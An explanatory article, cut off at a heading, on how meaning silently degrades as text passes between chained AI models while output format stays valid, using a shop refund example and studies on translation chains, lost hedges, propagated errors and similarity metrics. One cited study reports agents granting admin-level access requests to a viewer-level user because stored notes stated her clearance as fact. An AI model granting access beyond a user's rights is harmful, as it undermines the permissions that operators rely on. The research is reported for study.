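# Detecting changes of meaning behind stable format in chains of AI models

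## What it means for content to change while format stays valid

Many AI systems consist of several models that work in sequence, called a pipeline or chain. For example, one model reads an email and writes a record, another shortens or translates the record, and a third decides what to do about it. The point where one model's output becomes the next model's input is called a handoff. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Their output varies from run to run, so engineers usually place a format check at each handoff, a small program that confirms the output has the right structure. An output can pass this check even when its content is wrong, so detecting errors in content is a separate problem from keeping the format stable.

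Take a shop that handles refunds with a pipeline. A customer ordered a coat and a pair of shoes for €120, and the shop sent them in two parcels. The coat arrived. The shoes, worth €40, did not. The first model reads the customer's complaint and writes a record in JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields:

```
{"order": "A-1047", "total_eur": 120.00,
 "reason": "did not receive the second parcel"}
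```

A schema (a formal description of what a valid record looks like) requires text under "order", a positive number under "total_eur" and non-empty text under "reason". The second model tidies the record for the payments department and writes the reason as "did not receive the parcel". The record still matches the schema. The third model, which sets the sum, refunds €120 instead of €40, and no component reports an error.

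Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, call such data "locally valid but globally corrupting". In their example, a program misreads the merged header cells of a revenue table, and later steps compute growth rates from the wrong columns. Such errors also change form as they pass from one model to the next. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), one model gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, and the next model derives "an 8.3% YoY increase" from it. Anyone who reads only the later text sees the growth rate but not the wrong figure behind it. Each model in that design receives only its predecessor's text, not the source documents. *AgentAsk* (2025) lists mistaken units among the errors that later steps reuse without scrutiny.

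Better format checks do not help much here. Engineers can already force valid structure with constrained decoding, which limits a model at each step to continuations the schema allows, but the values inside that structure can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a verified one. GPT-5.4, which led the overall ranking, produced schema-valid JSON 99.3% of the time and exactly the right value 79.8% of the time. The best value accuracy on plain text alone was 83.0%. Part of the gap between valid structure and correct values comes from wording, because the exact-match rule marks "United States" wrong where the answer key has "American". How much of the gap is real error depends on what counts as a change of content.

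### Required content

To describe what went wrong in the refund record, one first has to fix what should have survived. Let x₀ be the text at the origin of the chain, xₖ the output of step k, and R a function that extracts from a text the facts, values and qualifications that every step must pass on unchanged. The extract is the required content. Silent corruption is present at step k whenever

R(xₖ) ≠ R(x₀)

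although xₖ has passed its format check and nothing has raised an error. Where such losses build up over several steps, the term is meaning drift. For the refund, R might return the order number, the total, the type of complaint and the parcel concerned. At the origin the last of these is "parcel 2". After the tidying step it is blank.

Mazhar and colleagues use "silent semantic corruption" more narrowly, for runs in which the final answer changes while the sequence of models and tools stays almost the same. The definition above applies at every handoff, regardless of the sequence, even if a later step repairs the damage.

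R depends on the purpose of the chain. If the shop used the record only to count complaints by type, the parcel would fall outside R and the shorter reason would do no harm. Somebody has to decide beforehand what R includes, which for a payment record means listing fields. This is much harder for a legal memorandum, where two lawyers would probably draw up different lists. R can also be hard to compute from free text. A program can read a number out of a field without judgement, but working out which parcel a customer means takes a reader, which in practice is often another language model with its own error rate.

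Once R is fixed, it also determines which changes a step may make. Translating the reason into German replaces every word but can leave R unchanged. A summary discards detail on purpose. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) gives an example of a sentence compressed by a human editor. In the original, a mother superior "will attend the hearing on Friday, he said", while the short version keeps only "will attend" and drops the event, the day and the attribution. That loss is acceptable to a headline writer but not to a clerk who schedules the hearing. The amount of altered text is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is acceptable, since the refund record lost only one word.

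Some steps have to alter required values, such as when they convert euros to dollars. The test then compares R(xₖ) with T(R(x₀)), where T is a declared transformation. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) includes the same kind of transformation in its formulas. There, T covers any compression, redaction or filtering the designers intended, and only a mismatch beyond T counts as a fault. Rounding to whole euros is therefore corruption unless the designers declared it. The same rule applies to additions. If the customer gave no cause for the missing parcel and a later version says "lost by the courier", the extract has a value where it previously had a blank, so the two extracts differ.

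### Semantic equivalence and its hard cases

For order numbers and sums, "differs" is plain enough. Prose needs a criterion for sameness of meaning, and the usual one rests on entailment. In the definition that Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis use, a text T entails a text H if a person who reads and trusts T would infer that H is most likely true. They also give a logical version. Write φ for the logical content of a text and B for the background knowledge that all speakers share; then T entails H if

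(φ_T ∧ B) ⊨ φ_H

that is, if H must hold whenever T and the background knowledge hold. Entailment has a direction, and the entailed text carries a subset of the information in the other, as *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) puts it. Two texts are semantically equivalent if each entails the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, add that the judgement has to take in the context: the single word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to a question about the capital of France it entails the full sentence.

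The refund record fails this test even on a generous reading. One could argue that the original reason entails the shortened one, since a customer who missed the second parcel missed a parcel. But the entailment doesn't hold in reverse, because a reader can't infer "the second parcel" from "the parcel".

Two-way entailment is a stricter standard than the one people apply when they judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (Kovatchev, 2022) reports an annotation of 520 sentence pairs in which ten crowd workers judged each relation separately. Of the pairs that a majority accepted as paraphrases, 64% entailed each other in both directions, 28% in only one direction and 8% in neither. Of the pairs that entailed each other in both directions, 94% also counted as paraphrases. In one pair, the sentences differed in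 whether girls around the world get a good school education or "have higher chance of getting" one. The workers rated the pair 4.7 out of 5 for similarity and called it a paraphrase, but found no entailment in either direction. A test for a chain of models needs to catch this kind of change.

*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) objects that two-way entailment is all or nothing and penalises harmless extra detail. A table in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives an example. An automatic classifier labelled "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" as not entailing each other, although their closeness score was 0.974 out of 1. Most readers would agree with the closeness score. But the example mainly shows a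 weakness of the classifier rather than of two-way entailment, and a graded score has its own problem when texts pass through many steps.

Four cases test the definition harder than the refund does.

Suppose one step in a chain rewrites a parcel's weight from 200 g to 0.2 kg. A string comparison finds a difference, but the background knowledge B includes the fact that a kilogram is a thousand grams, so each text entails the other. This holds only while the number keeps its unit. If the next step copies 0.2 into a field that holds grams, the parcel's recorded weight becomes 0.2 g. In a laboratory report, even "200 g" and "0.2 kg" may differ in meaning, since "0.2 kg" can suggest a measurement to the nearest hundred grams.

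Reordering a list can change its meaning while its format stays valid. Order doesn't matter in a list of a customer's allergies, but it matters a great deal in the turns of a conversation, which is why Singh and colleagues score right values in wrong positions as zero. Reordering can also change what a reference elsewhere points to. For example, if some step sorts the shop's list of parcels by weight, "the second parcel" may now mean the coat.

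Suppose a step drops the word "may" and turns "the drug may cause headaches" into "the drug causes headaches". The new sentence entails the original, but the original doesn't entail the new one, so the definition classes the change as a loss of equivalence. Models make this change often. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty. The share of paraphrases that shifted in certainty ranged from 37.5% for GPT-5.4-nano to 64% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the scientific and medical tasks together, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Human annotators agreed only weakly with one another on such judgements, with a coefficient of about 0.25 where 1 is perfect agreement, so any single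 judgement is uncertain. However, the judge model agreed with the annotators' average view better than a typical annotator did.

Whether a lost hedge matters depends on what the next step does with the statement. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested this with an agent (a model that takes actions) deciding on access requests from Alice, a user with only a viewer's rights. When the agent's stored notes said "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests, which was every request that an admin could make. When the notes said "Alice is probably an admin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none, Llama 3.1 70B granted 24%, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B granted 40%. The scenarios are artificial and few, but the difference is large, and two commercial memory products that Kwon tried rewrote tentative remarks as flat statements. In a chain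 like this one, "probably" belongs in R as much as the clearance itself. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that evaluation methods that split text into claims keep "X is true" separate from "X is likely true".

The definition misses changes of tone, because entailment only covers what is true or false. For example, a model might rewrite "I have now written three times about the second parcel and I am furious" as "The customer has written three times about the second parcel and is dissatisfied". A lenient reader would accept that each sentence entails the other, but if the shop's next step sorts complaints by urgency, the rewrite has lost information that step needs. If the change is purely stylistic, such as from curt to courteous, even a strict reader would find every factual claim intact. Where tone matters, the designers have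 to write it into R as a separate item, such as a field for urgency.

### Why closeness does not carry along a chain

Exact equivalence is transitive, meaning that if text A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. It would therefore be enough for each step in a chain to compare its output with its input. Practical tests don't guarantee this. Kuhn and colleagues concede that their automatic test is slightly "soft" and sometimes passes pairs that are not quite equivalent, so transitivity no longer strictly holds. They saw no noticeable harm from this when grouping sampled answers to a single question. Small differences matter more in a long chain, because each step starts from the slightly altered output of the previous one.

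A number makes the effect visible. Suppose each step loses 1.5% of some value, and a check at each handoff tolerates a difference of up to 2% from the previous step. Every check passes. After n steps the remaining share is 0.985ⁿ, and after twenty steps it is

0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about 74% of the original value is left, and the shop's €120 has become roughly €89. A check with the same 2% tolerance that compared each output with the origin would pass the first step, at 98.5%, and raise an alarm at the second, at 97.0%. Tightening the stepwise check is possible but expensive. To guarantee a total loss below 2% over twenty steps, each step could lose no more than about 0.1%, which is far finer than most measures of meaning can resolve.

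The calculation assumes that all the losses go in the same direction. Independent errors in both directions would partly cancel, and a typical total after twenty steps would be closer to 7% than 26%. Measurements are needed to tell which pattern applies, and the evidence on changes in certainty is mixed. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times and compared each version with the original. In radiology reports, the share of sentences that expressed more certainty than the original kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it went from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. In scientific findings, most of the shift came with the first rewrite, and later ones added little.

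Comparing a record with the previous step and comparing it with the origin are therefore different tests, and they can miss different errors. Once the tidying step has dropped "second", every later step that copies the record faithfully will match its predecessor, so the stepwise test has only one chance to catch the fault, while the test against the origin has a new one at each handoff. But the stepwise test identifies the step at fault, and it also catches errors that a later step reverses, such as a wrong conversion. Comparison with the origin needs a copy of the original text, which the later steps do not have in a design like that of *The Hallucination Snowball*. They can hardly reconstruct it either. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) argues that distinctions lost at an intermediate step are difficult or impossible for the final step to recover.

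### Hallucination, distribution shift and model collapse

Three better-known failures resemble silent corruption closely enough to cause confusion.

Hallucination is the nearest related concept. The word first described machine translations unrelated to their source and later spread to almost any fluent falsehood. Liu and colleagues try to unify these uses: an output hallucinates if at least one claim in it is false according to a stated reference, which may be a document, a database or the world at large. An omission can therefore corrupt a record without any hallucination. "Did not receive the parcel" contains no clearly false claim, since there is a parcel that the customer did not receive, but the refund is still €80 too high. If instead the first model invents an order number and all later steps copy it, the text is a hallucination from the start, yet R never changes after the first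 record. The customer's own email is therefore a better choice for the chain's origin than the first record.

An output can also be true but unfaithful to its input. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the input. Under the definition of required content, this counts as corruption. The strictness is justified because a step that corrects Google's founding year without flagging the change might also change a customer's address and get it wrong. A designer who wants corrections can declare them in T.

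Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives after deployment differs in its overall pattern from the data it learned from. Operators watch for it with statistics over many records, but these can miss corruption entirely. If two customers' refund amounts are swapped, both records are wrong, yet every average and histogram of refund amounts stays the same. A shift can also occur without corruption, as when more parcels go missing in December and every record is correct.

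Model collapse resembles the loss of meaning in a chain of rewrites, but it happens through training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that models degrade when each generation learns from text that earlier generations produced. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare patterns fade first while average performance looks stable, and later the range of outputs narrows and factual accuracy falls. In a pipeline, no model learns anything between steps, and the damage can happen to one record within seconds. Developers can mitigate collapse by keeping some human-made data in the training set, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes, but that doesn't repair a refund record that has already lost a word.

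### False alarms, misses, precision and recall

Any check on meaning can raise a false alarm by flagging a sound handoff, or miss a corrupt one. Two ratios summarise its performance. Precision is the share of flagged handoffs that are corrupt, and recall is the share of corrupt handoffs that are flagged. Neither ratio is enough alone, because a check can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything, which is of little use, or perfect precision by flagging only the most blatant case and missing the rest.

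Mazhar and colleagues took 32 tasks with attached files and deliberately damaged the content extracted from the files, for example by swapping table columns or introducing scanning errors into text. They then compared each damaged run with a clean one. Across 614 such pairs, using GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B, they recorded whether the run's path (the order of models and tools) had diverged and whether the final outcome had changed.

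| | Outcome changed | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Path diverged | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Path much the same | 15.3% | 4.5% |

If an operator treated every divergence in a run's path as an alarm, alarms would sound in 80.2% of runs. Both the path and the outcome changed in 39.9% of all runs, so the alarm's precision would be about 50%. Outcomes changed in 55.2% of runs, so its recall would be about 72%. An alarm that sounded on every run would do better on both measures, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 100%. Of the runs that did not diverge, 77% had a changed outcome, so in this experiment outcomes were, if anything, more likely to change when the path did not. The exact shares are specific to this setup, in which every run contained planted damage, but they give little reason to treat an unusual path as evidence of wrong content.

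Real traffic contains far less corruption, which lowers precision even for a good check. If 100 of 10,000 refund records are corrupt, a check that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Precision is about 15%, so staff open six or seven records for each real fault. A stricter threshold would reduce that work but let more wrong refunds through. The right threshold depends on how the business weighs staff time against wrong payments, and setting it requires measured error rates. Some proposed monitors do not have these yet. Hafez and colleagues state that they evaluated no alert threshold, sensitivity or false-alarm rate for theirs.

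## How meaning is lost along chains of models

Researchers measure this loss with an experiment modelled on the children's game of telephone. They give a model a text and an instruction such as "translate" or "rephrase", pass the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeat this up to a hundred times. They then compare the later versions with the original. Some texts lose almost nothing, while others end up with hardly any correct claims, depending largely on how capable the models are and how much their instructions let them change. Models lose meaning in four main ways: they replace an unusual detail with a more typical one, leave something out, drop a hedge, or calculate with a value that is already wrong.

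### Substitution by a more typical phrase

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 documents each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and mainly used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (8 and 7 billion parameters). In one example, each version quoted here reads like a sentence from a news report, but the events change. The original item began with a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. After fifty, the rock had struck the bus, which received $50,000 in compensation. After a hundred, the compensation went to a small car.

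To score such changes, Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and calculates the share that a trusted reference supports. The original document served as the reference and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. For the news articles, the score fell four to five times as steeply through Thai as through French, probably because the models were trained on much less Thai. In longer loops, which passed through two or four languages and used two or three models, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the claims after ten rounds (30 to 50 translations) and about 4% after a hundred rounds. FActScore ignores omissions, so a text that kept only one true claim would score 100%. The low scores therefore mean that the final texts consisted almost entirely of claims that the original didn't support.

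Such changes are not purely random. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, borrowed the idea of an attractor from research on human culture, meaning a value towards which some property of a text moves from many different starting points. They ran chains of 50 steps from 20 texts and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a straight line between the value in the original, y₀, and the value after 50 steps, y₅₀:

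y₅₀ = a + s·y₀

The slope s is the share of the initial difference between two texts that remains at the end. If s lies between −1 and 1, further chains of 50 steps bring the value closer and closer to a/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if a is 80 words and s is 0.2, the attractor lies at 100 words and has a strength of 0.8. A 300-word text then shrinks to 140 words after 50 steps and 108 after 100.

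Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when the models were asked to continue a text, weaker when they were asked to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were asked to rephrase it without changing its meaning. Results after one step predicted later results poorly. In one setting, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. The six models date from 2023 and 2024. None of the four properties is a measure of whether facts survived, so the study is better evidence that small tendencies add up than that any particular fact will change.

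When a text reaches an attractor and stops changing, its stability is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. They describe this as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, because each model call received only the latest sentence and a fixed prompt. When the models always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon settled on one sentence or alternated between a few. Llama 3.1 8B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The speaker, "we", disappeared in the first step and never came back. From then on, a check that compared neighbouring versions would have found only a harmless change of wording.

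When the models instead drew at random from the probable next words, they produced many more distinct sentences over the 50 steps. Some sentences still recurred, even when GPT-4o-mini and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns. The rest of the study used GPT-4o-mini and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Omission

A chain of models can lose most of a text's details when the model at each step decides what matters. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, in which they had marked 26 details. At each step, they told the model to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained across 100 runs, and most of the loss had occurred in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but the result of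 the council vote survived in only 30% of the chains. Percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared within one to three steps. The article shrank to about 50 words, so the model was mostly deleting details rather than replacing them. A final prompt asking for a version for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

The prompt invited the model to summarise, so some of this loss was expected. But it didn't specify which parts were important. In the terms of the refund example, the designers had left R to the model, which kept the city and dropped the survey figures. Human readers might not notice the loss either. In a companion experiment, participants rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals, although they recalled fewer facts from them.

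Summaries of summaries lose more than a single summary of the same length. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) showed this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to work out. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history, or eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, so the limit alone did not force the agents to leave any out. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what they gained with the full history.

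Liu then let the writer of each note read the record of all earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, although a weaker model benefited less. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes now contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. The models are current as of November 2026, so this kind of loss has persisted through several generations of improvement. However, it concerns knowledge that an agent has to infer from experience, which is harder to pass on than an order number that only has to be copied.

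There is a mathematical reason why access to the original record helps. Let X be the probability distribution over the texts that a chain might hold if the customer missed one parcel, and Y the distribution if the customer missed both. Let P stand for the next model step, which turns each text into a distribution over new texts. Geng and colleagues include a proof that

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well one can tell two distributions apart. A step that sees only the current text can keep the two cases as distinguishable as they were or make them less so, but it can never make them more so. If the chain writes "did not receive the parcel" in both cases, D is zero and stays zero at every later step. This holds for any model, however capable, as long as it gets no other information. A step that can also read the customer's email isn't bound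 by the inequality, because its output no longer depends on the current text alone.

### Loss of hedges

Single paraphrases of scientific and medical text raise the certainty of a statement more often than they lower it, as the previous section described. Chains of translation also make news articles sound more certain. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) followed 600 BBC articles through 12 round trips in 17 configurations, which varied the intermediate language, the model and the layout of the chain. Hedges became rarer, while evidential and factive markers, which present a claim as backed by evidence or as known fact, became more common. The prose also grew more formal, with more nouns in place of verbs. Passive phrases that name who did something, such as "approved by the council", declined especially fast, so later readers may not learn who acted.

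Ghafouri and Ferrara found that certainty can also move the other way. They wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolute, and scored each for certainty on a scale from 0 to 10. The initial scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten versions scored about 4.4. The most tentative versions gained about 1.7 points on average, and the most assertive lost about 2.3.

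These findings are compatible if models shift text towards a middling level of certainty and most news articles start below it, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly. Either raising or lowering certainty can do harm in a pipeline. If a customer writes "I definitely cancelled the order on Monday" and the record ends up with "the customer appears to have cancelled", the next model might reject a refund it should have approved. A check that only looks for missing hedges would not catch the added one.

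### Computation on a value that is already wrong

A step can also do its job perfectly and still produce a wrong result because its input was wrong. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested how long a planted error survives when models pass on a work briefing with twelve facts, such as who owns a task and when it is due. Each model rewrote the full briefing for the next, six times in all. After the third step, a program replaced one person's name with another plausible name. The wrong name survived to the sixth step in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. In undamaged copies of the same chains, the right name survived in 86% to 100%. The small model used, with 1.5 billion parameters, copied the false name about as reliably as the true one.

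The other eleven facts suffered no detectable damage, but nothing else in the briefing depended on the name, and no model could have worked out the right one from the message. Errors in sums and dates can spread because later steps calculate with them. If the shop charges a 10% handling fee on refunds, a model that starts from the wrong amount of €120 works out a fee of €12 and a payment of €108, when the right figures are €4 and €36. The record now contains three wrong numbers that are consistent with one another, so a check of the arithmetic passes. This is one way errors become harder to detect at later stages. Mazhar and colleagues similarly note that a subtle numerical error can get through extraction and validation and have no visible effect until a later step compares or calculates.

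### What stronger models and stricter instructions change

Much of the loss in the translation chains comes from the models rather than from repeated copying itself. Zeng ran the briefing experiment without planted errors on two models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts were still correct after six steps in each of five message formats. No facts were lost when the messages were in plain prose and the model was told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. An extra reasoning task at each step made the messages 24% to 53% longer but had no measurable effect on the facts. With the small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, 61% to 82% of the facts survived.

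The small model's JSON messages kept a stable format while their content changed. Only 1% were invalid, but only 80% of the facts were correct after the first conversion from prose to JSON, and about 75% after six steps. Free prose started with more facts correct but lost 22 percentage points over the next five steps, compared with 5 for JSON. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of fields makes facts easier to copy by giving each one its own place. A strict format can therefore slow later losses, but the validity check does not detect the large initial loss.

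The test used artificial briefings, only two main models and a task in which each step had to repeat everything. Chains that summarise or edit are harder, and DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of round trips through document edits, covers editing. Still, the result limits what one can conclude from the older studies. Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable, based on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. That claim is too strong for current models that only have to copy a short text.

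Settings mattered a great deal even for the small models. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the translation test on 30 news articles at different temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. With the temperature near zero, accuracy when translating through French dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at 1.0 it kept falling. A prompt that forbade any addition, omission or change also preserved more than the standard prompt. Neither remedy restores anything already lost, and a low temperature can just as easily preserve an early mistake.

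### Valid structure with wrong values

The first step of many pipelines has to find facts in a long document, which is harder than copying them from a clean list. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, the share of valid JSON exceeded the share of correct values by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points across all the models. The gap grows with the difficulty of the source. The table gives the model with the most correct values for each kind of source.

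| Source text | Best model | Valid JSON | Correct values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 14.2 points |
| Text from document images | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 32.3 points |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 62.3 points |

All the models received text, even where the source was an image or a recording, so poor image or audio processing by the models does not explain the drop. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years", and a model filled the field with "25 to 35". The value has the right type and is plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript reveals the mistake.

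It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from differences in wording. The benchmark also reports a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. On the encyclopedia passages, GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of the values exactly right and scored 88.7% on the softer measure. But partial credit introduces its own errors, since "25 to 35" gets more than half a point against "15 to 35 years" and "United States" gets nothing against "American".

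Constrained decoding, which forces a model to follow the schema, barely helps it get the values right. Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, valid JSON rose from 86.0% to 95.6% and correct values from 23.7% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.4, both figures fell slightly. The best systems of late 2026 may well do better, because newer models have replaced most of those tested and the benchmark switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning. But progress between generations was slow. Across all sources, GPT-5.4 got only 1.5 percentage points more of the values right than GPT-4.1. Singh and colleagues report that *LLMStructBench* (2026), a separate test of 22 models, also found that wrong values persist inside valid structure.

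### Why structural alarms fail in both directions

Engineers can monitor how a chain runs instead of checking its output. Common safeguards raise an alarm when a tool fails, a step needs too many retries or a run exceeds its budget. Mazhar and colleagues also tested this approach in the experiment where they damaged the contents of files and compared each damaged run with a clean one.

They logged which model acted next, which tool it called and whether the call succeeded, and they ignored all wording and values. This reduces a run to a sequence of events S. The distance between a clean run and a damaged run S′ is

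d = ED(S, S′) / max(|S|, |S′|)

where ED is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and |S| is the number of events in S. A distance of 0 means that the two runs took the same path. If a run of three events grows to nine through six insertions, d is 6/9, or about 0.67. Repeated clean runs of the same task usually differed by nothing at all, with a mean distance of 0.05, so large distances were rarely just noise.

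An alarm that monitors the path misses the 15.3% of runs whose outcome changed while the path stayed much the same. In one task, the researchers put a watermark on an image containing a list of fractions. The same models acted in the same order and called the same tools, but the final list was missing some of the fractions. The path depends on things like whether a tool call succeeded, which a wrong number usually doesn't affect. In the refund chain, €40 and €120 would go through exactly the same steps.

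The same alarm also sounds needlessly for the 40.3% of runs that took a different path to the same outcome. In one task, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine, with repeated calculations and fact checks, but the answer did not change. If the alarm also stopped the run, it would prevent this kind of repair.

The number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) has the same problem. Runs with an unchanged path and a wrong outcome used about as many tokens as clean runs, while the successful detours used 1.5 times as many at the median. Of the runs that used less than 1.2 times the normal number, 76.2% gave wrong answers. Very high token use was more informative, since only 16.3% of the runs above twice the normal number gave correct answers. An alarm set at that level would have been right about five times out of six in this experiment,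 where every run contained planted damage, but it would have missed every failure that used fewer tokens.

The exact shares depend on the models and on how they work together. GPT-5-mini recovered after a detour in 48.6% of its runs, Qwen3 235B in 38.3% and Llama 3.1 70B in 35.4%. All three are older models, and Mazhar and colleagues warn against applying the rates to other systems. Structural alarms also had one advantage in this test, because each run could be compared with a clean copy of the same run. An operator has no such copy and must compare the run's path with past runs on other inputs, which probably makes an unusual path even harder to interpret.

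## Metrics that compare the meaning of two texts

A run's path is a poor guide to whether its content is right, so the obvious alternative is to compare the texts. A metric takes an earlier and a later version of a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and a score below it triggers an alarm. The common metrics compare characters, words, vectors, logical relations or named fields, or have a language model make the comparison.

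In the refund complaint, the customer's original reason was "did not receive the second parcel". The tidying step turned it into "did not receive the parcel", a change that costs the shop €80. If another model had written "parcel 2 never arrived" instead, the payments department would still have everything it needs, so a useful metric should score that version well above the tidied one.

### Edit distance and ROUGE-L

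Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The tidied reason lacks 7 of the original's 33 characters, so it scores 1 − 7/33, or about 0.79.

ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summaries, works with whole words. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the original m and the rewrite n, then

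R = L/m,  P = L/n,  F = 2PR/(P + R)

and F is the score. For the tidied reason, L is 5, so R is 5/6, P is 1 and F is 0.91. The harmless "parcel 2 never arrived" shares only one word with the original and scores 0.20, so the metric ranks the two rewrites in the wrong order. It also gives the same 0.91 to "did not receive second parcel", which changes nothing, and to "did receive the second parcel", which reverses the complaint.

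Edit distance makes similar mistakes. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) compares "The cat sat on a mat" with two variants. The nonsensical "The mat sat on a cat" is only two character edits away, while "My cat sat on a rug", which is much closer in meaning, is six away.

Small changes lower the score even less in longer texts. If a 300-word email loses the single word "second", its ROUGE-L score is still 0.998, and a threshold strict enough to catch that would also flag nearly every harmless edit. But string metrics take almost no compute and always produce the same score for the same texts. They suit anything that has to stay exactly the same, such as an order number, where any score below 1 is an error.

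### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested models whose vectors have between 384 and 4,096 numbers. Developers train such a model so that similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

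cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Some monitors use 1 − cos(u, v) instead, under the name "drift".

Embeddings can capture that "parcel 2 never arrived" is about the same event as the original, although the two share only one word. However, the tidied reason would also score high, probably higher, because it has the same topic and nearly the same words. The model computes each vector without access to the other text, so it has to compress everything a later comparison might need into one list of numbers, and a single word like "second" has little influence on the result.

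### BERTScore

BERTScore keeps one vector per token (a word or part of a word) instead of one per text. A language model computes these vectors from the whole passage, so "parcel" gets a slightly different vector after "second" than after "the". Let x₁ to xₘ be the token vectors of the original and y₁ to yₙ those of the rewrite, all scaled to length 1. Each token is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text:

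R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F = 2PR/(P + R)

In the refund example, five of the original's six words also appear in the tidied version, and "second" is matched to the most similar word there. With invented match values of 0.98 for each of the five and 0.70 for "second", R is 0.93, P is 0.98 and the score is about 0.96. Averaging hides the loss of one important word. The harmless rewrite would score higher than it does under ROUGE-L, because "arrived" and "receive" have related vectors, but it would probably still score below the tidied version.

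### Entailment models

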